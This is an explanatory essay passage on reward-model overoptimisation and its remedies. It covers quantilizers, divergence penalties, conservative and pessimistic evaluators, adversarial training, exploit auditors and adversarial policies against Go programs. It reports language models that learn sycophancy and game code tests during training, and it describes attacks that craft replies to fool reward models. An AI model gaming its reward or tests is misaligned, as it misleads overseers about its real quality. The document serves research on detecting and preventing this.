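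Best-of-n sampling has a similar limit, since it can make a reply at most $n$ times as likely as the original model does. But a quantilizer achieves the highest expected score under such a limit, because it puts as much probability as the limit allows on the highest-scoring actions. *when to use quantilization*, a blog post on Taylor's results, warns that adding a term for rarity to the score is not a substitute for quantilizing. An agent that picks the single action with the best adjusted score puts all its probability on that action, so its hidden harm has no limit.

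The guarantee is useful only if $q$ is chosen well. In the earlier example, one draft in 10,000 is dangerous, has a true value of −100 and outscores every other draft. Picking from the top 10% gives an average true value of 1.65, the top 3% gives 1.93, the top 1% gives 1.64, and the top 0.1% gives −6.9. To know that 3% is about right, the designers would need to know how common and how harmful the dangerous drafts are, in which case they could probably remove them. If the trusted distribution is riskier than this, or its best actions are hardly better than its average ones, simple imitation may be better.

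Turner and Baker object that nobody has said where the trusted distribution should come from or how to set the threshold. They ask how the designers of an agent meant to produce diamonds could ensure that most of the selected plans really produce many diamonds. They doubt that any threshold would work if the trusted distribution made all plans equally likely. A distribution that imitates people is a more sensible start, but an accurate model of a person may put nearly all its probability on one action, which leaves the agent little to choose from.

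For a language model, the reference policy is an obvious candidate, which answers part of the objection. The threshold remains a problem, and MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers also behave poorly in repeated games. The limit applies to one decision, and the factors multiply over several decisions. If a chatbot picked each word fragment from the top half of the reference distribution, a particular reply of 50 fragments could become $2^{50}$ times as likely, or about a million billion times. To avoid this, the chatbot would have to rank whole replies, and an agent that acts over weeks would have to rank whole plans.

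### Small changes that add up

The same accumulation weakens penalties on KL divergence when an agent makes many decisions in a row. A small average divergence of 0.05 per decision adds up to 10 over 200 decisions, about as much as choosing the best of 60,000 drafts would produce.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) shows the effect in a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes. The policy decides how much insulin to give, and its flawed reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step let patients' glucose levels drift far outside the healthy range. A penalty on differences in dose is very small in this case, but a penalty on differences in the states that patients reach is large.

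Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalise differences in the *occupancy measure*, the share of time that a policy spends in each state taking each action, with later steps counting for less. They also replace the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\right] - 1$$

Here $\pi$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ are the two policies' occupancy measures. The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, while the KL divergence averages its logarithm, so the chi-squared divergence is far more sensitive to behaviour that was rare under the reference policy. Raising a reply's probability from one in a million to 1% gives a KL divergence of 0.08 and a chi-squared divergence of 100. Raising it to 100% gives a KL divergence of 13.8 and a chi-squared divergence of about a million.

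Limiting chi-squared divergence also blocks the construction behind catastrophic Goodhart in many cases. Between the two rows of the heavy-tailed example, the KL divergence falls from 0.15 to 0.0003, but the chi-squared divergence rises from about 100,000 to about 100 million. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average score can rise by at most $\sigma\sqrt{\chi^2}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of scores under the reference policy. A limit on chi-squared divergence therefore limits how much the average score can rise whenever $\sigma$ is finite, even if the tails are heavy.

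The main theorem in "Correlated Proxies" concerns true reward. It assumes that the learned score and the true reward have a positive correlation $\rho$ across the situations and actions that the reference policy produces. Then

$$\frac{\Delta_{\mathrm{true}}}{\sigma_{\mathrm{true}}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{\Delta_{\mathrm{score}}}{\sigma_{\mathrm{score}}} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

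where each $\Delta$ is an improvement over the reference policy and each $\sigma$ a standard deviation under it. If the right-hand side is positive, the true reward has improved. That is a demanding condition. With a correlation of 0.5, the policy must achieve at least 87% of the largest rise in score that its divergence allows, and with a correlation of 0.9 it must achieve 44%. Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't guarantee that any such improvement exists.

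They tested the penalties in five environments. The results below are true rewards in four of them, where higher is better. Each figure is the median of five runs at the best penalty strength:

| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
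| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model (RLHF) | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |

Each of these penalties prevented the collapse that followed training without one. Penalising visited states helped a lot in glucose control, where penalising actions brought no improvement. A version that compared only states did worse in traffic control, at −2.18.

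For the language model, the gain from chi-squared divergence is small, and smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty. The "true" reward in this experiment came from a larger reward model. Laidlaw and colleagues did not train on it directly because they found that enough optimisation exploited it too.

As with the constraints in offline training, choosing the best strength required access to the true reward. The method also can't calculate the occupancy divergence directly, so it trains another network to estimate it. That adds a second learned function to the reward, although this network keeps learning from the policy's latest behaviour.

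In ordinary chatbot training, penalties on actions and on visited states are equivalent, because the chatbot gives one reply to a prompt it did not influence. They differ when the chatbot holds long conversations or uses tools, because each reply then affects what it sees next. If the broadband company's chatbot becomes slightly vaguer at every turn, no single reply looks unusual, but many more customers may end up angry and without a connection.

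### Near the reference policy or near the reward data?

All these methods measure distance from a reference policy. But if a reward model is reliable anywhere, it is on text like the replies its judges compared. If the reference policy wrote those replies, a penalty for moving away from it also roughly penalizes moving away from that text. Often the replies came from another source, so staying close to the reference policy may not keep the language model's output where the reward model is reliable.

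Suppose the broadband company buys a reward model trained on conversations about billing. Its chatbot's everyday replies about routers are out-of-distribution for the reward model before training starts. If the reference policy promises a refund 10% of the time and the reward model overrates refunds by 5 points, the best policy at $\beta = 1$ promises one 94% of the time. The KL divergence is only about 2, because the reply was already common. Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem gives no guarantee here either, since the correlation it assumes may be absent.

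Suppose instead that the judges compared replies written by the company's best engineers. The reward model may score these replies accurately, but the chatbot would rarely write them, so the KL penalty discourages the replies worth learning.

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, measure closeness to the reward data directly. Their method, *behaviour-supported policy optimization* (BSPO), applies the support constraint from offline reinforcement learning to word fragments. The reward model keeps the language model's next-fragment predictor and jointly learns to score replies and to predict each next fragment in its training replies. Its prediction $b(a \mid s)$ estimates how likely fragment $a$ is to follow the text $s$ in the reward data.

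A fragment counts as supported if $b(a \mid s) > 0$. (A neural network gives every fragment some probability above zero, so in practice the rule needs a small positive cut-off.) The action-value target is then

$$y = \begin{cases} r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\big[Q(s',a')\big] & \text{if } b(a\mid s) > 0 \\[4pt] Q_{\min} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $Q_{\min}$ is the lowest value that any action could have. Unsupported fragments get this worst value, so training makes them less likely. A KL penalty, by contrast, also lowers the reward for unusual replies that the reward model can judge perfectly well.

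Dai and colleagues prove that their idealised method improves the policy at every step until it reaches the best policy that uses only supported fragments. "Best" here means best according to the reward model's scores, which include its errors.

To check whether support is a useful signal, they collected replies from throughout training and paired each with the initial model's reply to the same prompt. A larger reward model served as the gold standard, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The smaller reward model agreed with it on 75.91% of pairs when the replies were supported and 58.10% when they were not, where guessing would give 50%. So support separates more reliable scores from less reliable ones, but about a quarter of the judgements were wrong even when the replies were supported.

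They then trained a 7-billion-parameter policy against reward models with 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. Most of the methods they compared, including a KL penalty, led to overoptimisation. With BSPO, the learned and gold-standard scores both rose throughout training at all three sizes, and the gold-standard score ended higher than with any other method. The number of unsupported fragments per reply stayed low with BSPO but rose sharply with the other methods as overoptimisation began.

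KL penalties of different strengths did not prevent overoptimisation. BSPO did, even though it moved further from the initial policy than the KL-penalised policies. Distance from the starting point was evidently a poor guide to where this reward model could be trusted. Because the judge was again a model, the result doesn't show that people would have preferred BSPO's replies.

BSPO and the chi-squared penalty treat rare replies in almost opposite ways. Once a reply's fragments pass the cut-off, BSPO doesn't penalize the policy for always giving that reply, even if the starting model gave it one time in a million. The chi-squared penalty is heaviest for this kind of change. BSPO therefore suits a reward model that is accurate across its training data, including the rare parts, while the chi-squared penalty suits one that is accurate on average but has isolated large errors.

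BSPO checks each action separately, as support constraints in offline reinforcement learning do, so a long reply can pass every check and still be unlike anything in the data. BSPO's predictions of which actions the data supports are then extrapolations themselves.

Dai and colleagues also point to prompts unlike those in the reward data. If customers ask about a router released after the judges finished their work, the reward model may be unable to score any reply reliably, whether common or rare.

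## Can the learned evaluator itself be made harder to exploit?

Constraints on the search don't correct the evaluator's errors. In the robot example, a support constraint keeps the agent away from the untried action, but the network still estimates its value at 10 instead of 2. Designers can also try to correct the estimate. One way is *pessimism*, which means lowering a learned score where data are thin or estimates disagree. Another is to find inputs that the evaluator scores incorrectly and retrain it on them.

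### Lowering the scores that a search would pick

In 2020 Aviral Kumar and three colleagues proposed *conservative Q-learning*, which trains an action-value function with two extra terms in the loss:

$$L(Q) = \alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\mu}\big[Q(s,a)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big) + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big]$$

Here $D$ is the dataset, $y$ is the usual Q-learning target, and $\mu$ is a distribution that favours actions with high estimated values. The last term is the ordinary training loss, which pulls each estimate towards its target. The first term is the average estimate over the actions a search would pick, so training pushes those estimates down. The second term has a minus sign, so training pushes the estimates for recorded actions up. Without it, the estimates for good actions that are common in the data would fall too. The number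 $\alpha$ sets how strong the pessimism is.

If training could adjust the estimate for each action separately, the loss would be lowest at

$$Q(s,a) = y - \alpha\left(\frac{\mu(a\mid s)}{\beta(a\mid s)} - 1\right)$$

where $\beta$ is the data-generating policy. Say that policy took one action 99% of the time and another 1% of the time, while the search picks each of them half the time. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the rare action's estimate falls by 4.9 and the common action's rises by 0.05. A single estimate can therefore still be too high. But the average over the actions the search picks falls by $\alpha$ times the chi-squared divergence between $\mu$ and $\beta$, which is 2.4 in this case and can never be negative.

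The lower-bound guarantee depends on this average. If $\mu$ matches the agent's policy and $\alpha$ is large enough to outweigh the errors from limited data, the policy's estimated value in each recorded situation is no higher than its true value. On many tasks, the method's final return was two to five times that of earlier offline methods.

If an action never appears in the data, no term in the loss offsets the penalty on its estimated value, so the untried action's estimate falls from 10 to below the familiar action's 5. The same would happen if the untried action's true value were 8, so pessimism can rule out good actions, just as a support constraint does. Unlike with a support constraint, the network can still rank an unusual action above familiar ones if the evidence from similar actions is strong enough to outweigh the penalty.

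*Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) applies the same loss to design problems. An engineer has records of past designs, such as proteins or robot bodies, with their measured quality, and wants a better design without running more experiments. The model learns to predict quality, so $y$ in the loss is now the measured quality. Training finds the inputs whose scores should be lowered by starting from recorded designs and following the model's gradient uphill for 50 steps, much as the panda attack follows a classifier's gradient. The final search also takes 50 steps, starting from the best recorded design, so it stays roughly where training has already lowered the scores.

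Trabucco and colleagues prove that the model's average prediction over the designs that the search finds is no higher than the average true quality of those designs. This is weaker than their summary of the theorem, which says that the model never overestimates designs near the data, because the model could still overrate any particular design. The proof assumes that small changes to a design change its quality only slightly, that the network behaves as extremely wide networks do, and that $\alpha$ is large enough. Their method adjusts $\alpha$ automatically to keep the designs that the search finds from scoring too far above the recorded ones, but it doesn't check that the resulting $\alpha$ is large enough for the theorem.

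Trabucco and colleagues tested their conservative model on a benchmark of seven tasks. Each method proposed 128 designs and was scored on the true quality of its best one. The conservative model came first or within one standard deviation of first on four tasks, with an average normalised score of 0.985, compared with 0.750 for following the gradient of an ordinary model. The ordinary model's designs also got worse if the search ran for too many steps, while the conservative model's stayed good.

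Judging a method by the best of its 128 proposals is generous, however, because it uses the true measurement to discard the failures. In three of the four tasks with continuous designs, the conservative model's median proposal was worse than the best design already in the records. The gap was largest in a task that required choosing the 5,126 weights of a controller for the Hopper robot. The best recorded controller scored 1.0, compared with 0.375 for the conservative model's median proposal and 0.092 for the ordinary model's. Pessimism helped a lot, but in these three tasks an engineer who built a proposed design without testing it would probably have been better off with the best recorded one.

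### Lowering scores where reward models disagree

Designers can also train several reward models and treat disagreement among them as a warning. They might score each reply by the lowest of the models' scores, or by the mean minus some multiple of the standard deviation. Here are three replies that the broadband company's chatbot might give, with invented scores from three reward models:

| Reply | Three scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus one standard deviation |
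|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart the router | 1.5, 1.6, 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Promise a refund | 2.8, 3.0, 3.2 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Gibberish | 12, 4, −4 | 4.0 | −4 | −2.5 |

The plain mean selects the gibberish. Both pessimistic rules reject it but select the refund, because all three models learned from the same judges that apologetic replies are good, and disagreement between models reveals only the errors they don't share.

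Shared errors also limit how much averaging can reduce the optimizer's curse. Averaging five models with independent errors reduces the overestimate for the highest-scoring of 1,000 equally good replies from 3.2 standard deviations of a single model's error to 1.4. If half of the error variance is common to all the models, averaging five reduces the overestimate only to 2.5, and adding more models cannot reduce it below 2.3.

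Early results with language models are consistent with this. In 2023 Thomas Coste and colleagues tested ensembles in a version of Gao and colleagues' experiment. Using the ensemble's lowest score, or penalising disagreement between its members, almost eliminated overoptimisation in best-of-n sampling, and did the same in reinforcement learning when combined with a small KL penalty. Later that year, Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it, because every member made some of the same mistakes. Ensembles worked better if their members had been through separate pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from general text, than if they differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning.

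The experimental design may explain part of the difference. In Gao and colleagues' set-up, the gold-standard model that measures success also produces the training labels, so the labels have no systematic errors that every reward model would learn. Human labels do have such errors, and changing the order of the training data doesn't stop a reward model from learning them.

A later test suggests that disagreement is informative only when it is large. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained two reward models that differed only in their random seeds and compared their disagreement with a gold-standard score. On ordinary replies the correlation was −0.05, so penalising disagreement there would mostly add noise. On replies from a policy trained to provoke disagreement, it was −0.70. (They use one symbol both for plain disagreement and for a measure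 that subtracts a multiple of the second model's score, so the −0.70 may partly show that the second model recognised bad replies.)

### Training on replies that fool the reward model

Bukharin and colleagues used large disagreements to find training examples. Their method, Adv-RM, trains a language model to write replies that a target reward model $R_1$ likes and a second reward model $R_2$ dislikes. Its reward for a reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

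$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y) > T(x)\\[3pt] R_1(x,y) - C & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The threshold $T(x)$ is the average score that $R_1$ gives to the starting model's replies, and $C$ ensures that a reply below the threshold always earns less than one that passes it. The tested values of $\lambda$ were between 8 and 12, so once a reply passes the threshold, lowering the second model's score by one point increases the reward as much as raising the target's score by about ten. The search therefore concentrates on replies that the second model scores very low.

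The attack worked on three leading reward models. Human judges compared 50 pairs of replies for each model and agreed that it had scored the worse reply higher in 100% of cases for a Skywork model with 27 billion parameters, 83% for a Nemotron model with 70 billion and 79% for a Nemotron model with 340 billion. The Skywork model gave high scores to replies that just repeated the prompt, the smaller Nemotron model to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the larger one to replies without punctuation.

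To repair a reward model, Bukharin and colleagues pair each adversarial reply with an ordinary one, automatically label the ordinary one as better, and add about 1,000 such pairs to the training data. The label is wrong if the second reward model wrongly gave the adversarial reply a low score, but the human judgements suggest that this is not very common. Adding more pairs made results worse, possibly because the attacks were too similar to one another.

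Ordinary training rarely found replies this bad. In experiments with a gold-standard judge, Bukharin and colleagues trained a policy for three times the number of steps that gave the best result. They counted a reply as a severe failure if its score from the target was above average but its gold-standard score was among the very lowest. This policy failed severely on fewer than 3% of prompts, compared with 93% for the adversarial policy. Training on the adversarial replies still helped ordinary RLHF, which could then run for two to three times as many steps before the replies got worse. The best policy from those runs was only slightly better than before, and the procedure needed three times as much computation as standard RLHF.

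Bukharin and colleagues tested the repaired models by training a new adversarial policy after each round, and after two rounds the attack no longer succeeded. But this was the same kind of attack, which can only find errors on which two reward models disagree. Its failure could mean that the reward model has no serious errors left, or that the two models share all the errors that remain. Two rounds is also not many, and Go programs still lost to newly trained opponents after repeated adversarial training.

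A wider range of attacks gives a less comforting result. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, studied reward models together with the models that rank search results, since both kinds give a score to a text. For reward models, they took rejected replies and edited them until they outscored the preferred reply. Each attack could run for 512 steps and try 256 variants at each step. A separate test inserted an irrelevant sentence into the preferred reply and counted a success if the score rose. They ran every attack anew on each trained model:

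| Training method | Random typing and word edits | Word swaps guided by gradients | Plausible word swaps | Inserted sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% |
| On random edits | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.79% |
| On gradient-guided swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% |
| On inserted sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% |
| Combined | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |

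The combined method also trains on small changes to the numbers that represent each word inside the network. It protected best, or tied for best, against every type of attack used in training. Its accuracy on ordinary comparisons was almost unchanged (62.9% instead of 63.3%).

The column for plausible word swaps is the most informative, because no training method used them. In this attack, a language model proposes words that fit the context, and the attack keeps the swaps that raise the score. After combined training, it still succeeded 97% of the time, although it needed an average of 83 edits instead of 49. Not every success shows an error, since a swap may occasionally correct the rejected reply, but that can't plausibly explain a 97% success rate. Adversarial training therefore mostly made this attack slower.

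Slowing a search down can still be useful if the search that happens in training is weaker than the attack. Tamber and colleagues trained chatbots against the original and the combined reward models, and an AI judge compared the chatbots' replies on 1,774 prompts. With one KL penalty, the judge preferred the chatbot trained with the combined model 46.1% of the time and the other 39.9%, with the rest tied. With a weaker penalty, the margin shrank to 46.3% against 42.6%. These gains are modest, but the chatbots trained with the combined model also stayed closer to the reference policy.

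### Detecting exploitation during training

A reward model stays fixed after retraining, and a policy may find its remaining errors. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) add a second network, a classifier called the Auditor, to check every reply while the policy trains. They first train the Auditor alongside a language model called the Hacker, with the reward model frozen. The Hacker learns to write replies that the reward model scores highly, and the Auditor learns to recognise the Hacker's exploits. The Hacker gets less reward when the Auditor recognises one. A KL penalty keeps the Hacker's text fluent, so its exploits should be closer than scrambled text to what ordinary training would find.

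The Auditor takes as input the reward model's internal activations, the numbers from which the final layer computes the score, rather than the reply itself. An exploit and a good answer can have the same score but different activations. Beigi and colleagues collected 500 good replies and 500 exploits with similarly high scores. On average, the Auditor gave the good replies an 89% chance of being genuine and the exploits 21%. GPT-4, using only the text, gave 78% and 34%.

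The trained Auditor then adjusts the reward in ordinary RLHF:

$$R_{\text{gated}}(x,y) = R(x,y)\cdot A(x,y)^{\gamma}$$

where $A$ is the Auditor's probability that the reply is genuine and $\gamma$ sets the severity. At the best settings, good replies kept about 80% of their reward and exploits 5% to 7%. The formula makes sense only if scores are positive, because multiplying a negative score by a small number would raise it. A reward model's scores have no natural zero, so designers must choose one with care.

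Beigi and colleagues compared several remedies for three kinds of exploit. A sycophantic model gives up a correct answer when the user disagrees, and a model that games code tests writes programs that pass the visible tests without solving the problem. These are the results for one language model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters:

| Method | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Reply length (tokens) | Gaming of code tests |
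|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 44.8 | 142 | 3.8% |
| No protection | 67.6% | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9% |
| KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 261 | 43.7% |
| Averaged ensemble | 49.8% | 66.9 | 219 | 40.6% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 72.8 | 198 | 36.4% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's replies | 43.1% | 70.4 | 184 | 32.3% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 157 | 18.4% |

The averaged ensemble removed about half of the sycophancy that training had added but less than a third of the gaming. Adv-RM did somewhat better. Beigi and colleagues say Adv-RM is limited because reward models trained on the same data share the same biases, so they don't disagree about a flattering reply. Eisenstein and colleagues found the same weakness in ensembles.

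The row above the Auditor's is a control. It shows the result of retraining the reward model on the Hacker's replies, while the Auditor uses those replies to train a separate classifier. The classifier did much better, which suggests that the activations contain information that the score leaves out.

An Auditor is a learned function, and the policy's reward rises with its output, so training can push the policy to exploit the Auditor's errors. Beigi and colleagues freeze the Auditor before the final training stage and argue that ordinary training puts less pressure on it than the Hacker did. That isn't obvious, since the gated reward and the Hacker's reward both largely favour high-scoring replies that the Auditor accepts. The final training run is therefore a search against the frozen Auditor, which withstood it fairly well, but training a new Hacker against the frozen Auditor would be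 a stronger test. The Auditor also transferred unevenly to exploits it had not learned from. One trained only on sycophancy reduced average reply length from 347 tokens to 178, but reduced the gaming of code tests only from 61.3% to 48.2%.

### Editing out known failures

If the activations reveal an exploit, designers can also change how the reward model uses those activations. Many reward models end by computing the score as a weighted sum, $r = w \cdot h$, where $h$ is the list of activations and $w$ is a list of weights. In *HARVE*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) edit only $w$, without further training.

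A toy evaluator has two activations, one for correctness and one for a confident tone, with weights of 2 and 1. An honest reply with activations of 1.5 and 0 scores 3, while a bluffing reply with activations of 1 and 1.5 scores 3.5. Setting the weight on tone to zero leaves the honest reply at 3 and reduces the bluffing reply to 2.

In a real reward model no single activation stands for tone. Liu and colleagues collect pairs in which the reward model preferred a flawed reply to a good one, and average the difference between the two sets of activations. This gives a direction $v$ for each kind of failure. With several kinds, they build a matrix $P$ that picks out the part of $w$ lying along any of these directions, and subtract it:

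$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \alpha P w$$

An $\alpha$ of 1 removes that part exactly. The chosen values ranged from 1.1 to 2.5, so the edited models penalise the features they used to reward.

They assembled 1,203 pairs of good and flawed replies covering 13 kinds of failure, and held back 967 of the pairs to test the edit. Lawyers helped write most of the good replies, and GPT-5-mini rewrote each good reply to introduce one flaw while keeping its length and structure. Before editing, eight open reward models preferred the good reply in 68% to 84% of the test pairs on average, but they did much worse on some kinds of failure. One model preferred the good reply only 21% of the time when the flawed version left out necessary caveats.

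Liu and colleagues edited each model to remove the three or four kinds of legal failure on which it did worst. They report an average gain of 21.1 percentage points on new examples of those failures, although their results for individual models average 24.0. Fine-tuning on the same examples achieved much less. On the remaining kinds of failure, their results show small declines for three of the eight models, although they state that all eight improved. Seven of the eight improved on a separate test of chat, code, mathematics and safety, but that test is not fully independent because Liu and colleagues considered performance on it when choosing $\alpha$.

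All of these tests used fixed lists of pairs. Nobody searched for new replies that fool the edited models, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not use the edited models in RLHF. The edit removes three or four directions from a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and an optimiser can raise the score along any of the others. HARVE is an easy repair for failures that designers already know about, but there is no evidence yet that it protects against an optimiser searching for new ones.

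### Correcting the reward model while the policy learns

Designers can retrain the reward model on human judgements of the replies that a policy produces during its training. This amounts to adversarial training with the policy as the attacker. It avoids the mismatch between attacks and ordinary training because it corrects only errors that ordinary training has exposed.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) showed what can happen without such corrections. People compared short video clips of agents playing Atari games or controlling simulated robots. Normally they kept comparing new clips as the agent improved. In one variation, they made all the comparisons at the start, when the agent still behaved almost randomly, and the reward model was then fixed. This sometimes led to bizarre behaviour. In Pong, an agent learned to avoid losing points but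 not to score any, which could produce endless rallies. Near-random play contains few long rallies, so the early comparisons contained little evidence about whether a rally should end.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), by Lorenz Wolf, Robert Kirk and Mirco Musolesi, studied repeated correction in language models, again with a model in place of human judges. Overoptimisation decreased from one round to the next as the reward models came closer to the true preferences, though each round helped less than the one before. Restarting the policy from the original model each round was reliable but limited how far it could improve. Policies that carried on from the previous round often failed to recover if they had overoptimised early.

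These results bear on a disagreement about how much robustness matters. On one view, a fragile reward model makes RLHF more expensive but does not make it fail, because people's judgements correct each exploit as it appears. The reward model only has to be right about the text the current policy produces, and only until the next batch of judgements arrives. Greater robustness would then only reduce the number of labels needed. Larger models have tended to need fewer labels anyway, and if they did not, companies would have commercial reasons to fix the problem.

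The number of extra labels could still be enormous, depending on how well each correction generalises. If a policy can reach 1,000 kinds of exploit and each round of labels eliminates half of those that remain, about 10 rounds are enough. If each round eliminates 1%, it takes nearly 700. In the worst case, where a correction fixes only the exploit that people saw, the reward model contributes almost nothing and designers might as well train the policy directly on human judgements. Tamber and colleagues' results are a reason for caution, because reward models trained on three kinds of textual attack remained almost as vulnerable to a fourth.

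Training may also produce outputs faster than people can label them. Small amounts of reinforcement learning can bring out abilities that a language model already has, and a modest number of labels may be enough for this. Training the model to outperform every person at a task could take far more steps, and designers would probably rely on the reward model for most of them. The argument also assumes that people can recognise an exploit, but a reply that misleads the reward model may mislead them too.

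More cautiously, designers can train a trial version of the policy, have people judge what it does, correct the reward model, and then discard the trial version and start again from the earlier policy. They continue only when people approve of the result, so the policy they keep has never received a reward for an exploit that people caught. This requires extra labels, but Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi found that policies often don't recover from early overoptimisation, which is a good reason to collect them.

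Discarding a trial version of an agent removes what it learned, but doesn't reverse the actions it took. Jenner objects to relying on later corrections because the first exploit may already be irreversible if an agent can transfer money or operate machinery during training. In that case, extra labels help only if people judge the plan before the agent carries it out.

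## Can an opponent drive a trained policy into situations where it plays badly?

Human correction usually stops when training ends, but an opponent can go on looking for situations that the released policy handles badly.

### Changing what a policy observes

Early attacks on policies used the same method as the panda attack. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, applied it to policies that play four Atari games from the screen image. They altered the image just before it reached the policy, in the direction that made the policy's preferred action less likely. A change of 0.001 to each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, often cut the score by half or more. An 8-bit image can't record a change that small, so an attacker would need access to the numbers inside the program.

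Most opponents have no such access. A pedestrian can change what a self-driving car's camera records only by moving. An attacker who controls the software around a policy can also interfere in other ways, such as by removing some of the policy's legal actions. Kujur (2026) tested this in *When Actions Disappear*, mostly on small poker games. The rest of the evidence here concerns opponents who can only make ordinary moves.

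### Winning without standing up

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, trained opponents of this kind in simulated sports between two robots. They call the policy under attack the *victim*. Because the victim's policy never changes, the game becomes an ordinary reinforcement learning problem for the attacker. If the attacker takes action $b$ in situation $s$, the next situation is $s'$ with probability

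$$T_{\text{adv}}(s' \mid s,b) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s,a,b)$$

where $a$ is the victim's action, $\pi$ its policy and $T$ the physics of the game. The attacker doesn't need to know $\pi$, because it can learn from the results of its own games.

In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker to reach a finish line. An ordinary blocker stopped the runner in 47% of games. The adversarial policy stopped it in 86%, although it never stood up and lay on the ground in a contorted position. It trained for less than 3% as many steps as the runner.

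Gleave and colleagues tested whether the adversary won by physically blocking the runner. They replaced the runner's information about the blocker's position with a fixed value, so the runner could no longer see what the blocker was doing. This runner beat the adversary in 99% of games, so the adversary had been winning through the runner's observations. Against the ordinary blocker, the same change raised the runner's losses from 47% to 78%.

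Opponents that moved at random or didn't move at all won less than 1% of the time in both this game and sumo wrestling, so strange behaviour alone was not enough to win, though they won 30% to 50% of penalty shootouts. Random noise was similarly poor at exposing the digit classifiers' weaknesses. The attack also worked much better on humanoid robots than on simpler four-legged ones. This fits the earlier arithmetic about many small effects, but the two kinds of robot differ in other ways too.

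When Gleave and colleagues trained the runner against the adversary, the runner learned to beat it. A second attack then found a new adversary that, unlike the first, won by getting in the runner's way. That may be progress, since the blocker's task is to block the runner.

The simulated athletes were not very good at their sports, so their weaknesses might have come from a lack of skill. Go programs are a stronger test because they play far better than any person.

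### A lost position with an estimated value of 1.0

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. Either player may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. The player who controls more of the board wins.

The strongest programs learn from *self-play*, meaning games against copies of themselves. Their network outputs probabilities for the next move and an estimate of the chance of winning, which is a learned evaluator. A tree search uses both outputs to look ahead and favours moves that lead to positions with high estimates. The number of *visits* measures how much the program searches before each move.

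In *Approximate Exploitability* (2020), Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues trained their own version of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-play program, and then trained an opponent to beat it. Like AlphaZero, the opponent used tree search, but it used AlphaZero's policy to predict its replies. The opponent learned to reach nearly full boards on which AlphaZero would lose if both players passed. AlphaZero's network valued these positions at 1.0, a certain win, and AlphaZero passed. In one case, a longer search lowered the estimate to 0.23, but the program still passed.

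Timbers and colleagues suspect that AlphaZero saw such boards only at the very start of training and later lost what it had learned from them. They compare the position to an image of noise that a classifier confidently labels as a dog.

The exploit depends on how the game is scored. Most computer Go software counts the board as it stands, whereas human players would agree to remove the opponent's hopeless stones before counting, and AlphaZero would win. The example shows that the evaluator was wrong, but it is little evidence of whether AlphaZero could lose a real fight.

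### The attack on KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Their first adversary exploited the scoring rules by getting KataGo to pass too early, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing when a pass could change the result, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. They repeated the attack on the repaired program and found a weakness unrelated to scoring.

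The adversary starts with a random network and plays against a fixed copy of KataGo. It learns only from its own moves, because the aim is to beat KataGo, not imitate it. When it looks ahead, it uses KataGo's network to predict the replies. It can run that network on any position but has no access to the weights. An untrained adversary would lose every game against the strongest version and learn little, so training starts with early, weak versions of KataGo. The adversary then faces stronger versions, and finally the strongest one with increasing amounts of search.

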